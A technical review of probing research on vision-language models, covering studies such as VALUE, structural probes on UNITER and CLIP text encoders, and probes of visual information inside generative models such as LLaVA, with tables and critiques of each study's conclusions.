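Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues see this as support for Hewitt and Liang's warning that a multilayer probe may learn the task itself, and they suggest that linear probes may be the better choice. Their argument is only partly convincing. The multilayer probe recognized objects from captions it had not seen in training, so BERT's vectors must contain information about the object. This isn't surprising, since a caption usually names it. The multilayer probe may well have learned to turn that information into one of 80 categories. This step was less necessary with VSE++, because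 its training had already moved the vectors of captions toward those of matching COCO photographs, and so arranged them by what the scene contains.

The linear scores might also be too low because the probes stopped training after 30 passes over the data, and training can be slow when some dimensions have much larger values than others. Rescaling the dimensions, as in the driving study, would test this. A control task would show how much the larger probe could memorize.

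### Probing for links between phrases and regions

*Behind the Scene* (Cao, Gan and colleagues, 2020) introduced VALUE, a suite of probing tasks for fused models, and applied it to UNITER and LXMERT. UNITER processes words and image regions together in 12 layers. LXMERT has nine layers for words alone, five for regions alone, and five more in which the two exchange information.

Both models exchange information through attention. At each layer, 12 attention heads assign weights that determine how much each position draws on every other. For head k, αᵢⱼᵏ is the weight that position i gives to position j. Cao and colleagues trained one probe on these weights alone:

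p(c | i, j) ∝ Σₖ (wₖ αᵢⱼᵏ + μₖ αⱼᵢᵏ)

Here c is the label for the pair, and wₖ and μₖ are learned numbers. (The published formula has αᵢⱼᵏ in both terms, which would make one of the learned numbers redundant. The second term was presumably meant to be the attention from j back to i, as written here.)

A second probe uses the vectors eᵢ and eⱼ that the model computes for the two positions at one layer:

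p(c | i, j) ∝ wᵀ (W₁eᵢ ⊙ W₂eⱼ)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. Cao and colleagues call this a linear classifier, but the multiplication lets it compare a word with a region, which a linear probe on joined vectors can't do. The classifier also has about 1.2 million weights at each layer, enough to memorize many training examples.

They tested both probes on Flickr30k Entities, a dataset in which people have marked the image region that each caption phrase describes. In the detection task, the probe predicted whether a phrase and a region belonged together. In the classification task, it assigned each matching pair to one of eight types, such as people, clothing or animals. The table gives accuracy in percent. For LXMERT, the layers listed are those in which words and regions interact.

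| Input to the probe | Detection, UNITER | Detection, LXMERT | Type, UNITER | Type, LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Attention, untrained model | 50.0 | 50.0 | 58.0 | 66.0 |
| Attention, trained model | 52.0 | 53.7 | 75.1 | 54.5 |
| Vectors, layer 1 | 56.86 | 53.68 | 93.51 | 93.35 |
| Vectors, layer 5 | 59.12 | 52.59 | 94.05 | 92.62 |

The high classification scores give almost no evidence about links between words and image regions. A probe that recognizes the phrase "a man" can answer "people" without using the image, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the caption can leak the answer. UNITER's score is nearly the same from the first layer to the twelfth, as expected if the probe were only recognizing nouns. A text-only baseline would show whether the probe needs the image. Random guessing is too low a baseline, since attention in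 an untrained LXMERT gave 66%, more than in the trained model.

Detection tests for these links, and its scores were close to chance, but some individual attention heads clearly respond to them. In UNITER, the average attention weight from regions showing animals to the phrase describing them was as high as 0.285, compared with 0.139 to a random phrase. The best head for animals gave the correct pair more attention than any other pair 53% of the time, but the figure for body parts was only 23%.

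These results may be compatible. A detection probe classifies each pair separately, using the same threshold for all images and object types, while the attention measures compare pairs with one another. Cao and colleagues similarly suggest that attention behaves differently for different types of link, which the detection task mixes together. A probe that had to pick the right region for a phrase from all the regions in the image would be a fairer test.

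### Relations that the probe reads from the caption

Cao and colleagues also probed pairs of regions in the Visual Genome dataset for about 30 kinds of relation, such as "wearing" and "holds". One control probed the object detector's original vectors, before the fused model had processed them. The other replaced the caption with one from an unrelated image.

| Input to the probe | UNITER, own caption | UNITER, unrelated caption | LXMERT, own caption | LXMERT, unrelated caption |
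|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's vectors | 36.38 | 36.38 | 36.38 | 36.38 |
| Layer 5 | 47.67 | 37.49 | 36.45 | 36.43 |
| Layer 6 | 46.46 | 37.54 | 67.82 | 13.20 |
| Layer 10 | 55.66 | 37.06 | 69.66 | 12.07 |

The figures are the percentage of relations that the probe classified correctly. In LXMERT, the regions first interact with the caption at layer 6.

Most of the information about visual relations that Cao and colleagues' probes found in the region vectors probably came from the caption. With an unrelated caption, UNITER's scores stayed within about a point of the detector's at every layer. LXMERT's scores didn't improve until the regions could interact with the caption, and then they almost doubled. Visual Genome's captions describe parts of the image, so a caption might well say that a man is wearing a hat. Cao and colleagues conclude that both models register visual relations, but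 these results show only that text reaches the regions, not that the models derived the relations from the picture.

With an unrelated caption, LXMERT's score fell to about 12%, far below its score one layer earlier, so the wrong caption must have made information about the picture harder to decode. Cao and colleagues attribute this to LXMERT's design, which forces image regions to attend to the text, while image regions in UNITER can attend very little to text that doesn't match.

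LXMERT's score on detecting whether two regions are related at all rose from 77% at layer 5 to 87% at layer 6 even with an unrelated caption, reaching the same level as with the correct one. An unrelated caption can't indicate which regions are related, so the rise must have some other cause, which the paper does not identify.

### Whether words and regions mix

VALUE also tested how much words and regions mix inside the model. For each image and caption, Cao and colleagues took all the word and region vectors at one layer and divided them into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. They compared these groups with the true division into words and regions using normalized mutual information, which is 1 if the two divisions are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

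Cao and colleagues scored how separate a model's representations of words and image regions are at each layer, and interpreted a low score as deeper fusion. On Flickr30k Entities, UNITER's score fell from 0.36 at the first layer to 0.20 at the last, while an untrained copy stayed at 0.99 at every layer. LXMERT's score rose from 0.42 to 0.75 over four of its interacting layers and then dropped to 0.43. Cao and colleagues suggested that LXMERT keeps words and regions apart because it uses separate weights for each.

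But k-means finds the two groups that differ most. A low score means only that the biggest difference among the vectors is no longer between words and regions, and a linear probe might still tell the two apart perfectly. Vectors can also be mixed without any word being matched to the right region, as UNITER's near-chance scores on detecting links suggest.

### Attention weights compared with removing the input

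VALUE's best-known conclusion is that text matters more than images when these models make decisions. The evidence comes from UNITER's summary position, whose final vector is the usual input for later tasks. For each head j, Cao and colleagues added up the attention that this position gave to all the words, and did the same for all the regions:

I(M, j) = Σ αᵢⱼ, summed over the positions i that belong to M

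Here M is either the words or the regions, and αᵢⱼ is the weight that the summary position gives to position i at head j. On average, the words received more attention than the regions, especially in the middle layers. In an untrained model, the regions received 0.66 and the words 0.28, because there are usually more regions than words. Training therefore moved attention toward the words.

Attention weights are weak evidence of importance, because a position's contribution also depends on its vector. By the middle layers, the word vectors may also contain information from the image, so attention to a word can pass on image information too.

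In *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) avoided both problems. Instead of training a probe, they removed parts of the input and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. They tested five fused models (UNITER, LXMERT, ViLBERT, VisualBERT and VL-BERT) that had all started from BERT's weights and been trained on the same captioned images.

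In one direction, they hid a phrase in the caption and had the model fill it in. They then repeated the test with the image removed, by replacing every region's vector with an average one. The loss was the number of bits needed to encode the hidden words:

loss = − Σ log₂ p(hidden word | rest of the caption, image)

In the other direction, they hid an image region and had the model predict what kind of object it showed, with and without the caption. They calculated the loss as the KL divergence between the model's predicted probabilities and the object detector's.

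Removing the image raised the loss on words by up to 25%, but removing the caption raised the loss on regions by only 1% to 10%. So the models used images to predict words much more than they used words to predict what regions showed.

The 25% probably overstates how much the images contribute. BERT's loss on the hidden words was 7.44 bits, and further training on captions without images cut this to 5.39. The fused models did better than 5.39 with images but worse without them, although they had learned from similar captions. If images had only added information, removing them should have left the fused models about as good as the caption-trained BERT, so some of the damage must come from giving the models an input they were not used to. The percentages for words and regions are also not strictly comparable, because they come from different kinds of loss.

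Frank and colleagues also removed only the regions that overlapped with the object named by the hidden phrase. This hurt the models' predictions less than removing the whole image, which means much of the image's benefit came from the rest of the scene. But the effect grew when they removed overlapping regions more aggressively, which suggests that neighboring regions had still carried some information about the object. These results are better evidence of links between words and regions than anything in VALUE's detection task, because they show that the models' own predictions depend on the object's region.

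The caption probably helped the models so little in predicting regions because the object detector that supplied the labels was often wrong. Where a phrase's noun matched one of the detector's categories, the detector's top label agreed with it only 38% of the time. A caption that mentions a girl doesn't help a model predict a label if the detector has labeled her as something else, so the models would have gained little accuracy from using the text. Changing the training loss, the starting weights or the order of training made no real difference, nor did hiding more of the neighboring regions. Frank and colleagues did not test the explanation by retraining a model on accurate labels.

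Cao's and Frank's results seem to conflict because they measured different things. Cao's emphasis on text rests on attention weights at the summary position, while Frank's finding that images have a strong effect comes from a removal test on predictions at individual words and regions. The removal test still weakens the argument from attention, because it shows that what the model computes at the words depends heavily on the image.

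The relation probes detected plenty of caption information in the region vectors, yet removing the caption hardly affected how well models identified regions. The studies used different versions of UNITER and LXMERT, but the simplest explanation is that this information reaches the region vectors and the models make little use of it when naming objects.

### Color, position and size

Salin, Farah and colleagues (2022), in *Are Vision-Language Transformers Learning Multimodal Representations?*, probed UNITER, LXMERT and ViLT, a fused model that takes in image patches instead of detected regions. They built new datasets to make it harder for a probe to succeed from the text alone. According to Farah (2021), *Sondage des représentations Vision-Langage*, a presentation of the same project, the team trained linear probes on the models before and after fine-tuning and compared them with probes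 on the text model BERT and two image encoders. They also paired captions with the wrong images, because a probe that does just as well with the wrong image must be getting its answer from the text.

The models combined text and image to represent color, but seemed to rely on regularities in the text for position and size. These are often easy to guess from a caption, since an elephant is usually large and the sky is usually above everything.

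UNITER and LXMERT receive each region's coordinates as part of their input, but they seem not to have learned to connect those coordinates with words such as "left". Color may be easier because a model can find it within a single region, while "left" and "large" usually involve a comparison with something else in the picture. Farah suggests that the object detector limits what these models can learn, which fits the poor labels that Frank and colleagues found.

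The findings of a later benchmark, *ColorFoil* (2024), are consistent with the result for color. It tested seven image-text models on color words using their outputs, without probes or further training. Two fused models, ViLT and BridgeTower, did much better than the dual encoder CLIP and its variants. The models also differ in their training, so fusion may not be the reason.

Salin and colleagues found that the models could detect fine differences between an image and a caption altered to change its meaning, a more encouraging result than the one for altered captions in the dual encoders. In a fused model, words and regions interact before the probe is applied, so a linear probe may find the result of a comparison it could not make itself.

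Fine-tuning on tasks that involve both images and text did not necessarily make the models better at combining the two. A model can get better at answering questions about pictures by learning which answers are common. Farah reports that multimodal performance depended heavily on the training data.

### What training with images did to the language side

VALUE also includes nine tests of sentence representations from SentEval, a toolkit designed for text models. Cao and colleagues gave UNITER and LXMERT sentences without images and compared them with BERT, using the best layer of each model for each test. For LXMERT, they could use only the nine layers that process words alone. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the tests.

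| Property | BERT | UNITER | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence | 96.2 | 88.8 | 83.8 |
| Depth of its grammatical tree | 41.3 | 36.4 | 34.0 |
| Whether two neighboring words have been swapped | 87.0 | 81.6 | 64.9 |
| Tense of the main verb | 90.0 | 86.6 | 75.6 |
| Whether the subject is singular or plural | 88.1 | 83.4 | 78.8 |
| Whether two clauses have been swapped | 78.7 | 62.1 | 58.7 |

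BERT scored highest on all nine tests, and UNITER beat LXMERT on each. Cao and colleagues point out that UNITER started from BERT's weights while LXMERT's text layers did not, which may explain why UNITER did better. UNITER's starting point also means that its later training on images and captions made these properties harder to decode, unless the lack of images in the tests lowered its scores. UNITER normally receives image regions along with the words, so a sentence on its own may have produced unusual vectors. The gap between BERT and UNITER was largest for detecting swapped clauses, which training on image captions would rarely teach because most captions have only one clause.

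## Grammar and sentence meaning in models trained with images

UNITER did worse than BERT on VALUE's sentence tests, but images are only one possible cause. UNITER was also trained further on short captions rather than on books and encyclopedia articles, and its training tasks were different. Other models trained with images differ from text-only models in the same three ways, so a lower language score doesn't by itself show that images were the cause.

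### How the structural probe works

VALUE's tests assign one label to a whole sentence. The structural probe tests for grammar in more detail by checking whether the vectors of individual words reflect the sentence's parse tree, which shows how the words depend on each other. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the probe for ELMo and BERT, neither of which had been trained on parse trees.

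*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an essay on the method, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food." The words "store" and "was" are next to each other, but the chef is out of food, not the store. The parse tree links "was" to "chef", "chef" to "went", "went" to "to", and "to" to "store". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "chef" is at distance 1 from "was" and "store" at distance 4.

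The probe is a matrix B that maps each word's vector h to a space with fewer dimensions. The squared distance between two words in that space should equal their distance in the tree:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

Training adjusts B to reduce the average gap between the two sides over all pairs of words in many sentences. In the example, B would succeed if it mapped "was" to (0,0,0,0), "chef" to (1,0,0,0), "went" to (1,1,0,0), "to" to (1,1,1,0) and "store" to (1,1,1,1). The squared distance from "was" would then be 4 to "store" and 1 to "chef". Connecting all the words by the shortest possible set of links (a minimum spanning tree) recovers the parse tree.

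Squaring the distance worked considerably better in practice, and there is a geometric reason to expect this. Suppose a word has three dependents, each one link away from it and two links from each other. For ordinary distances to match these counts, any two dependents would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the word, which is impossible for three. Squared distances can match them if the directions from the word to its dependents are at right angles to each other, because 1² + 1² = 2.

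These distances don't show which of two linked words depends on the other. A second probe therefore predicts each word's depth in the tree from the squared length of its transformed vector, ‖Bhᵢ‖². Of two linked words, the one farther from the root depends on the other.

Hewitt and Manning found suitable transformations for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines, which included ELMo's word vectors before the model adds context. So the probe can't simply be learning the grammar on its own. It could still be using patterns that accompany grammar, such as grammatically linked words often being neighbors. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether such probes find abstract syntax or rely on heuristic and statistical cues.

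### Grammar in UNITER and ViLBERT

Milewski, de Lhoneux and Moens (2022), in *Finding Structural Knowledge in Multimodal-BERT*, applied both structural probes to BERT and to two fused models, UNITER and ViLBERT, which had started from BERT's weights and then trained on the same image-caption data under matched settings. They trained the probes on about 40,000 newspaper sentences with hand-checked parse trees and, separately, on about 149,000 Flickr30k captions, which they parsed automatically.

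On the newspaper sentences, the fused models scored well below BERT. The pattern across layers was similar, with the fused models doing best at the seventh of their 12 layers. On the Flickr30k captions, they did about as well as BERT on most measures. Milewski and colleagues conclude that multimodal training makes a model store less grammatical information, although they suggest that extra training on captions may explain the Flickr30k results.

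That practice could also explain the gap on newspaper text. A model trained further on sentences like "A man rides a horse" may lose some of what it had learned about long financial reports. Comparison with a version of BERT trained further on the same captions without images, like the one Frank and colleagues used, would test this. Without that control, the lower newspaper scores can't be attributed to images.

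The absence of images in the newspaper test is a less likely cause, because scores on the caption test hardly changed when Milewski and colleagues removed the images. This also means that seeing the picture didn't help the models represent the grammar of its caption. A picture could in principle settle an ambiguity, such as whether a boy or the girl he is looking at has the telescope. But the labels for the captions came from a parser that used only text. If the parser guessed wrong, a model that used the picture to get the right answer would be marked wrong.

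### Looking for the caption's structure in the image

Milewski and colleagues also tested whether the vectors of image regions form a tree that mirrors the caption's grammar. They built this "scene tree" from the caption's parse tree, keeping only the phrases that describe a marked region. The whole image is the root, and each region's parent is the nearest region above it in the parse tree, or the root if there is none.

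For the caption "A boy in a red shirt throws a ball", the boy and the ball would each connect directly to the whole image, and the shirt would connect to the boy. The shirt would then be one link from the boy and three from the ball. A structural probe on the region vectors should recover these distances if the model has organized the regions in the same way.

Milewski and colleagues found little sign that the fused models store the tree. The distance probe did worse on both models than on the object detector's original vectors, and its scores fell sharply through the layers, although UNITER's first layers stayed close to the baseline. The depth probe did slightly better on the fused models than on the baselines, but its scores varied from layer to layer without a clear pattern. The researchers suggest that the models' training tasks require only basic features of each object, so training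 does not encourage the models to store the tree.

The detector's vectors did fairly well even though the detector never received the caption. The probe could have achieved this by learning which kinds of object usually depend on which. In these trees, for example, shirts usually depend on people. A control probe given only each region's category would show how much of the score this explains.

A scene tree also depends on how someone described the picture. If the caption were "A red shirt is worn by a boy", the shirt and the boy would both be directly under the whole image in the tree. Flickr30k usually has five captions for each photograph, so one photograph can have several different trees. Failing to find these trees is therefore weak evidence that the models don't represent relations between objects.

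### Grammar in the text encoders of CLIP and FLAVA

Dual encoders make it easier to test language separately because their text encoders normally work without an image. *Seeing Syntax* (Dumpala, Arps and colleagues, 2024) compared the text encoders of FLAVA and several versions of CLIP with the language models RoBERTa and MiniLM. It also tested sentence models, which are language models trained further on text to produce a single useful vector for a whole sentence.

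Their probe, DepProbe, combines a learned distance like the one above with a linear classifier that predicts which of 37 grammatical roles, such as subject or object, each word has. The probe picks the word most likely to be the root and builds the tree downward from it. Its main score is the percentage of words that it both assigns the correct role and attaches to the correct word. The training set had about 10,800 English sentences and the test set about 1,600.

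| Text encoder | Trained to | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Fill in hidden words | 35.9 | 65.7 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 53.7 |
| MiniLM | Imitate BERT | 34.4 | 63.4 | 68.0 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| FLAVA | Match images and fill in hidden words | 32.3 | 56.9 | 60.8 | 57.0 | 48.6 |
| Sentence-MiniLM | Produce sentence vectors, starting from MiniLM | 34.0 | 59.6 | 57.6 | 37.2 | 22.8 |
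| CLIP | Match images | 33.0 | 37.9 | 26.2 | 21.2 | 17.2 |

Layer 0 holds each word's vector before the model combines it with any other word's, and all five encoders have about the same score there. Grammar then becomes much easier to decode in RoBERTa, MiniLM and FLAVA, with the best scores in their early or middle layers. CLIP's score rises slightly for two layers, then falls to about half its layer 0 value by the last layer.

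The probe on CLIP's sixth layer scored 26.4% on the training data and 26.3% on the test data, so memorization of the training sentences doesn't explain the low scores. The results also don't depend much on which words tend to occur together, since scores at the sixth layer fell by only three to four points for CLIP, FLAVA and RoBERTa on grammatical but nonsensical sentences. This partly answers the concern about statistical cues, although nonsensical sentences still have regularities in word order.

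### Why CLIP's later layers lose grammatical information

Dumpala and colleagues attribute CLIP's weaker results to its contrastive objective. A model can often match a caption with the right picture from the caption's words alone, but filling in a hidden word often requires knowing how the surrounding words fit together. FLAVA is trained on both tasks and scores much closer to RoBERTa than to CLIP.

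The comparison between CLIP and FLAVA isn't decisive, because the models also differ in their training data. The sentence models are stronger evidence. Sentence-MiniLM learned from text alone, yet its score fell from 59.6% at the third layer to 22.8% at the last, close to CLIP's. A larger sentence model based on RoBERTa fell to 20.0%, compared with 50.0% for RoBERTa itself. Training a model to represent each sentence as a single vector can therefore make grammar much harder to decode from the individual words, even without images.

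More data and larger models didn't prevent the decline. A CLIP model trained on 2 billion image-text pairs scored 17.5% at its last layer, almost the same as the original, which was trained on 400 million. Two larger models that started from pretrained RoBERTa weights and learned from 5 billion pairs scored only 15.7% and 14.6%. Dumpala and colleagues' conclusion that size and data make no difference fits the last layer better than the middle ones. At the sixth layer, the model trained on 2 billion pairs scored 32.1%, about six points more than the original.

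At CLIP's sixth layer, the probe identified words like "the" as determiners 95% of the time but attached them to the correct noun only 18% of the time. For direct objects, it got the role right 56% of the time and the attachment right 44% of the time, compared with 84% and 89% for RoBERTa.

CLIP's original text encoder processes text from left to right, so the vector for "the" contains nothing about the noun that follows. This may lower some scores, but it can't explain the decline, because the probe attached determiners correctly 53% of the time at layer 0, where no word's vector depends on any other. The two larger CLIP models can use words on both sides, and their last layers were no better.

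A more likely explanation is that CLIP compares an image with a single vector taken from the end of the text. The comparison doesn't use the final vectors of the other words, so training doesn't reward keeping them informative. PEcore's last layers lost local detail about images in much the same way. Some grammatical information might survive in the vector at the end of the text, which DepProbe doesn't use. To check, a researcher could train a probe on that vector to distinguish "A cat chases a dog" from "A dog chases a cat", with many different animals and verbs.

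Dumpala and colleagues give that pair of sentences to Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, which often draws the wrong animal doing the chasing. They note that either the text encoders or the rest of the generator could cause the error. The example is also poor evidence against CLIP in particular, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses two CLIP text encoders and T5, a language model trained only on text.

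### SNARE and EViL-Probe

Two benchmarks often cited alongside this work, SNARE and EViL-Probe, score models' outputs and don't train probes. SNARE, which Wang, Ding and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests grammar and meaning by asking a model to choose the text that fits an image. Dumpala and colleagues call it the closest work to their own, but point out that it relies on images while theirs uses only text. EViL-Probe is a 2024 collection of image-text tests.

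### Where training with images helps

Training with images can also improve what a text encoder represents. *Is BERT Blind?* (Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) found that CLIP's text encoder beat text-only models on tasks that require visual associations, such as naming the usual color of an object, but did worse on some tasks that involve no visual knowledge. Another study that year found that text-only models did better on GLUE, a standard collection of language tests.

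These results are compatible with CLIP's poor performance on grammar. A model can associate bananas with yellow without representing the structure of a sentence, which it needs to work out who is chasing whom. Contrastive training rewards a text encoder for representing what things look like, because appearance distinguishes one picture from another. But captions also describe appearance more often than most other writing does. A text-only model trained on the same captions would show how much of CLIP's advantage comes from the images.

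### Matching text-only models to images

Models trained only on text also learn something about how things look. *Probing Contextual Language Models for Common Ground with Visual Representations* (Ilharco, Zellers and colleagues, 2020) measured this by training a probe to map the vector of a noun in a caption to the vector of the matching object in the photograph. The image vectors came from an object detector. The probe was a small recurrent network followed by a linear layer.

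For a noun's vector ℓ, the probe Ψ produces a predicted image vector Ψ(ℓ). Training compares it with the correct image vector v and with the vectors of other objects:

loss = − log [ exp(Ψ(ℓ) · v) / Σ exp(Ψ(ℓ) · v′) ]

The sum runs over the correct object and all the others in the batch, so the loss is low only when the prediction matches the correct object much better than the rest. The researchers then tested the probe on 200 kinds of object that were not in its training data. For each noun, the probe had to pick out the right image patch from 1,000.

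| Source of the noun's vector | Exact patch found | Patch of the right category found |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.1% | 6.0% |
| BERT, control task | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| GloVe | 5.1% | 87.3% |
| BERT | 12.0% | 88.1% |
| LXMERT, text only | 13.7% | 90.3% |
| ViLBERT trained on many tasks, text only | 15.4% | 90.8% |

GloVe gives a word the same vector in every sentence, yet it was almost as good as BERT at finding the right category. The probe's mapping extended to new kinds of object, which is possible if things with similar word vectors also tend to look alike. The object detector may have made the task easier. It had learned to name all 1,600 categories in the study, including the 200 that were new to the probe, so its image vectors were already organized by category. An image-only encoder trained without labels would be a harder test.

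BERT was much better than GloVe at finding the exact patch because it could use the rest of the caption. When Ilharco and colleagues hid more and more of the surrounding words, BERT's advantage disappeared. BERT also did better when an adjective accompanied the noun. BERT's vector for "cat" in "a white cat" can encode the color, which helps the probe choose among several cats.

For the control task, Ilharco and colleagues randomly paired each category with the images of another, so that every "cat" might go with a picture of a dog. On categories from its training data, a probe trained on these pairs picked the assigned category 41% of the time, compared with 90% for the real pairs, so it could memorize many arbitrary pairings. On new categories, where memorizing can't help, it did no better than chance.

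The models trained with images beat BERT by only a few points, and some of that gain may come from the text of the captions they were trained on rather than the images. In a smaller test with 100 nouns and 100 patches, BERT found the exact patch 43% of the time, ViLBERT 53% and people 76%. With so few examples, the difference between BERT and ViLBERT could be due to chance, but the gap between the models and people is too large to be. The language models may not account for all of that gap, because people saw the patches themselves while the probe had only the detector's vectors.

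### Language models after visual instruction tuning

Visual instruction tuning takes a language model already trained on text and trains it further on questions and instructions about images. Any language ability lost at this stage would result from adding vision, but the new text could be the cause rather than the images.

*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) probed such models with two of SentEval's tests of sentence coherence. In the first, which VALUE also included, the probe must detect whether two clauses have been swapped; in the second, whether a word has been replaced by one that doesn't fit. The study used 5,000 sentences for each test and trained a logistic-regression probe at every layer.

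Both properties were easiest to decode in the middle layers. The researchers found that representations in these layers were also the best organized by what an image showed, so adding vision had not confined sentence meaning to a separate part of the network. To find out what the models lost in tuning, researchers would have to compare results from the same probes before and after it. For LLaVA-1.5, this means probing Vicuna, the language model it was built from.

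Palacios and colleagues tuned different layers of LLaVA-1.5 and a newer model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, then tested them on questions without images. This evidence is indirect because the tests score the models' answers and don't involve training probes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the average is over six tests.

| Model and layers tuned | Average | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | HellaSwag |
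|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, all | 62.4 | 60.5 | 41.6 | 67.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, middle | 61.9 | 61.4 | 41.4 | 66.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, early and late | 57.8 | 41.9 | 35.5 | 68.0 |
| OneVision, all | 69.3 | 77.7 | 69.7 | 65.5 |
| OneVision, middle | 69.3 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 65.7 |
| OneVision, early and late | 69.4 | 78.4 | 69.6 | 65.6 |

LLaVA-1.5 scored almost 19 points lower on CommonsenseQA and 6 lower on MMLU when researchers tuned only its early and late layers than when they tuned all of them. OneVision's scores barely changed. The layers' position in the network may not be the only cause, since this version of LLaVA-1.5 had about twice as many tuned layers as the middle-layer version, and the researchers also tuned the parts that convert words to vectors and back.

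The loss may not be a loss of linguistic knowledge either. CommonsenseQA and MMLU usually require a model to choose the letter of the correct answer, while HellaSwag compares the probabilities of possible endings to a text. In their probing experiments on images, Palacios and colleagues found that the late layers convert an answer into its letter. Tuning these layers without the middle ones may have disrupted this conversion but left the knowledge intact. Probes on the middle layers could test this.

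The structural probe could test for a loss of grammar in the same models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses it on large language models, with a separate matrix to reduce each layer's word vectors to 64 dimensions. Comparing its results on Vicuna and LLaVA-1.5 would measure the total change. Adding a third model, Vicuna tuned on the same conversations without the images, would show how much of that change comes from the images and how much from the text.

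## Visual information on its way through generative vision-language models

Visual information has to get from the image encoder to the last position of the language model to affect a generative vision-language model's answer. Probes along the way show where a property becomes decodable and where it becomes harder to decode.

The order of the input limits what each position can contain. Most of these language models use causal attention, so the vector at each position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. When the image comes before the question, as it usually does, the image tokens contain nothing about the question, the words of the question can draw on the image, and the last position can draw on both.

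### From the encoder to the projector

Probes can often decode simple facts about a scene from the encoder's middle-to-late layers. In the driving study, probes on the average of all patches could detect a pedestrian or a traffic barrel 5 to 20 meters away almost perfectly. They did worse at 30 to 50 meters, and Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that the performance gap between near and far objects arises in the encoder.

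Averaging may partly explain that gap, since a pedestrian at 30 meters took up only about 0.2% of the image. Probes on individual patches would show whether the encoder had failed to represent distant pedestrians.

The projector made little difference for most properties. In two models, Ovis2.5 and InternVL3.5, it slightly lowered accuracy on object count, but accuracy recovered inside the language model. These language models receive visual information only through the projector, so the projector must have made the count harder to decode without removing it. InternVL3.5's projector had a much larger effect on orientation (which way a pedestrian or bicycle was facing).

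*The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* tested 13 projectors by pairing questions with unrelated images. The probes chose among 20 categories, so chance was 5%. Depending on the model, they identified the attached image's category 74.4% to 78.5% of the time and the category the question called for 5.5% to 7.2% of the time.

The score for the question's category was bound to be near chance, because the projector never receives the question and the researchers paired images with questions at random. It is still a useful check that the pairing did not reveal the category. The score for the attached image doesn't show how much information the projectors lose, because the researchers didn't train the same probe on the encoders' output. The typical model scored 5 points lower with an irrelevant image attached than with no image, so the models did not ignore these images.

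### Image tokens inside the language model

Inside the language model, image tokens pass through the same layers as words. The similarity between the vectors of image tokens and words usually increases with depth, and some researchers use it to track how the image is processed, but it is a poor substitute for probing. When *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* replaced the image tokens with random noise, the models' accuracy fell by 38 to 50 points, yet four standard similarity scores could not reliably distinguish the noise from real images. The paper attributes much of the similarity to the weights that image tokens and words share, which push all vectors toward the same few directions.

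Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, studied what image tokens pass on to later positions. Each attention head computes a key and a value for every position. The keys help determine how much weight a later position gives each earlier one, and the head sums the values using those weights. The words of the question therefore receive information from the image through the values.

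The researchers tested the values from every head and layer of LLaVA-OneVision 7B on six tasks. Only the first task in the table used a probe, a linear classifier trained on five example images. For most of the others, they compared vectors directly, for instance by marking the part of the image whose values best matched the vector for a class name. The table compares the best values with the projector's output and with the original SigLIP, the encoder that LLaVA-OneVision's developers trained further. Higher scores are better, but the tasks use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row.

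| Task | Projector output | Best values in language model | Original SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating objects from background | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Outlining the same object in several images | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| Outlining a named class of object | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Outlining an object from a description | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Matching points on similar objects | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
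| Following an object through a video | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

The best values beat the projector's output on every task. By the data processing inequality, they can't contain more information about the image than that output does, so the language model's layers must have made the information easier to use. Liu and colleagues picked the best result from many heads and layers, which favors the language model. The gain of 2 points in the first row is therefore weaker evidence than the gain of 9 points in matching.

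The original SigLIP also beat the projector's output on every task. Liu and colleagues conclude that the encoder lost visual information during its further training as part of LLaVA-OneVision. But they measured the further-trained encoder only after the projector, so the projector could have caused some of the loss.

Scores on the outlining tasks rose until layers 14 and 15 of the language model's 28, then fell steeply. Scores on the matching tasks rose sharply between layers 7 and 10, then declined steadily. Liu and colleagues suggest that the later layers shift to producing text. The declines don't show that the later layers lost the information, because most of the tests used no trained probe that could adapt to a change in the form of the vectors.

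### Image tokens when the task comes first

If the prompt comes before the image, the image tokens can draw on it. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, tested what difference this makes in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B. They generated pictures of three simple objects, such as a red heart, a green triangle and a blue cross, with no color or shape repeated in a picture. They then put one of three kinds of question before the picture:

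- **Counting:** "How many shapes are red in the image?"
- **Yes or no:** "Is there a circle shape in the image?"
- **Spatial:** "What shapes are above the green square?"

The researchers trained linear probes to predict, from the image tokens covering one object, whether the question referred to that object. They trained a separate probe for each layer and task, using 1,000 images per task. Accuracy was near chance (50%) in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers.

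The control used the same images and labels but replaced the question with an empty prompt, a description of all the objects in the picture, or a description of three objects that weren't in it. New probes trained for each of these prompts performed at chance in every layer.

Without this control, the probes might have succeeded by learning a pattern from the image alone. For example, the objects that the questions referred to might have been red, or near the top of the picture, more often than the others. The same pattern would have been available under the control prompts, where accuracy was at chance, so this explanation is ruled out. The results with the two descriptions also show that putting text before the image isn't enough, even if the text names the objects.

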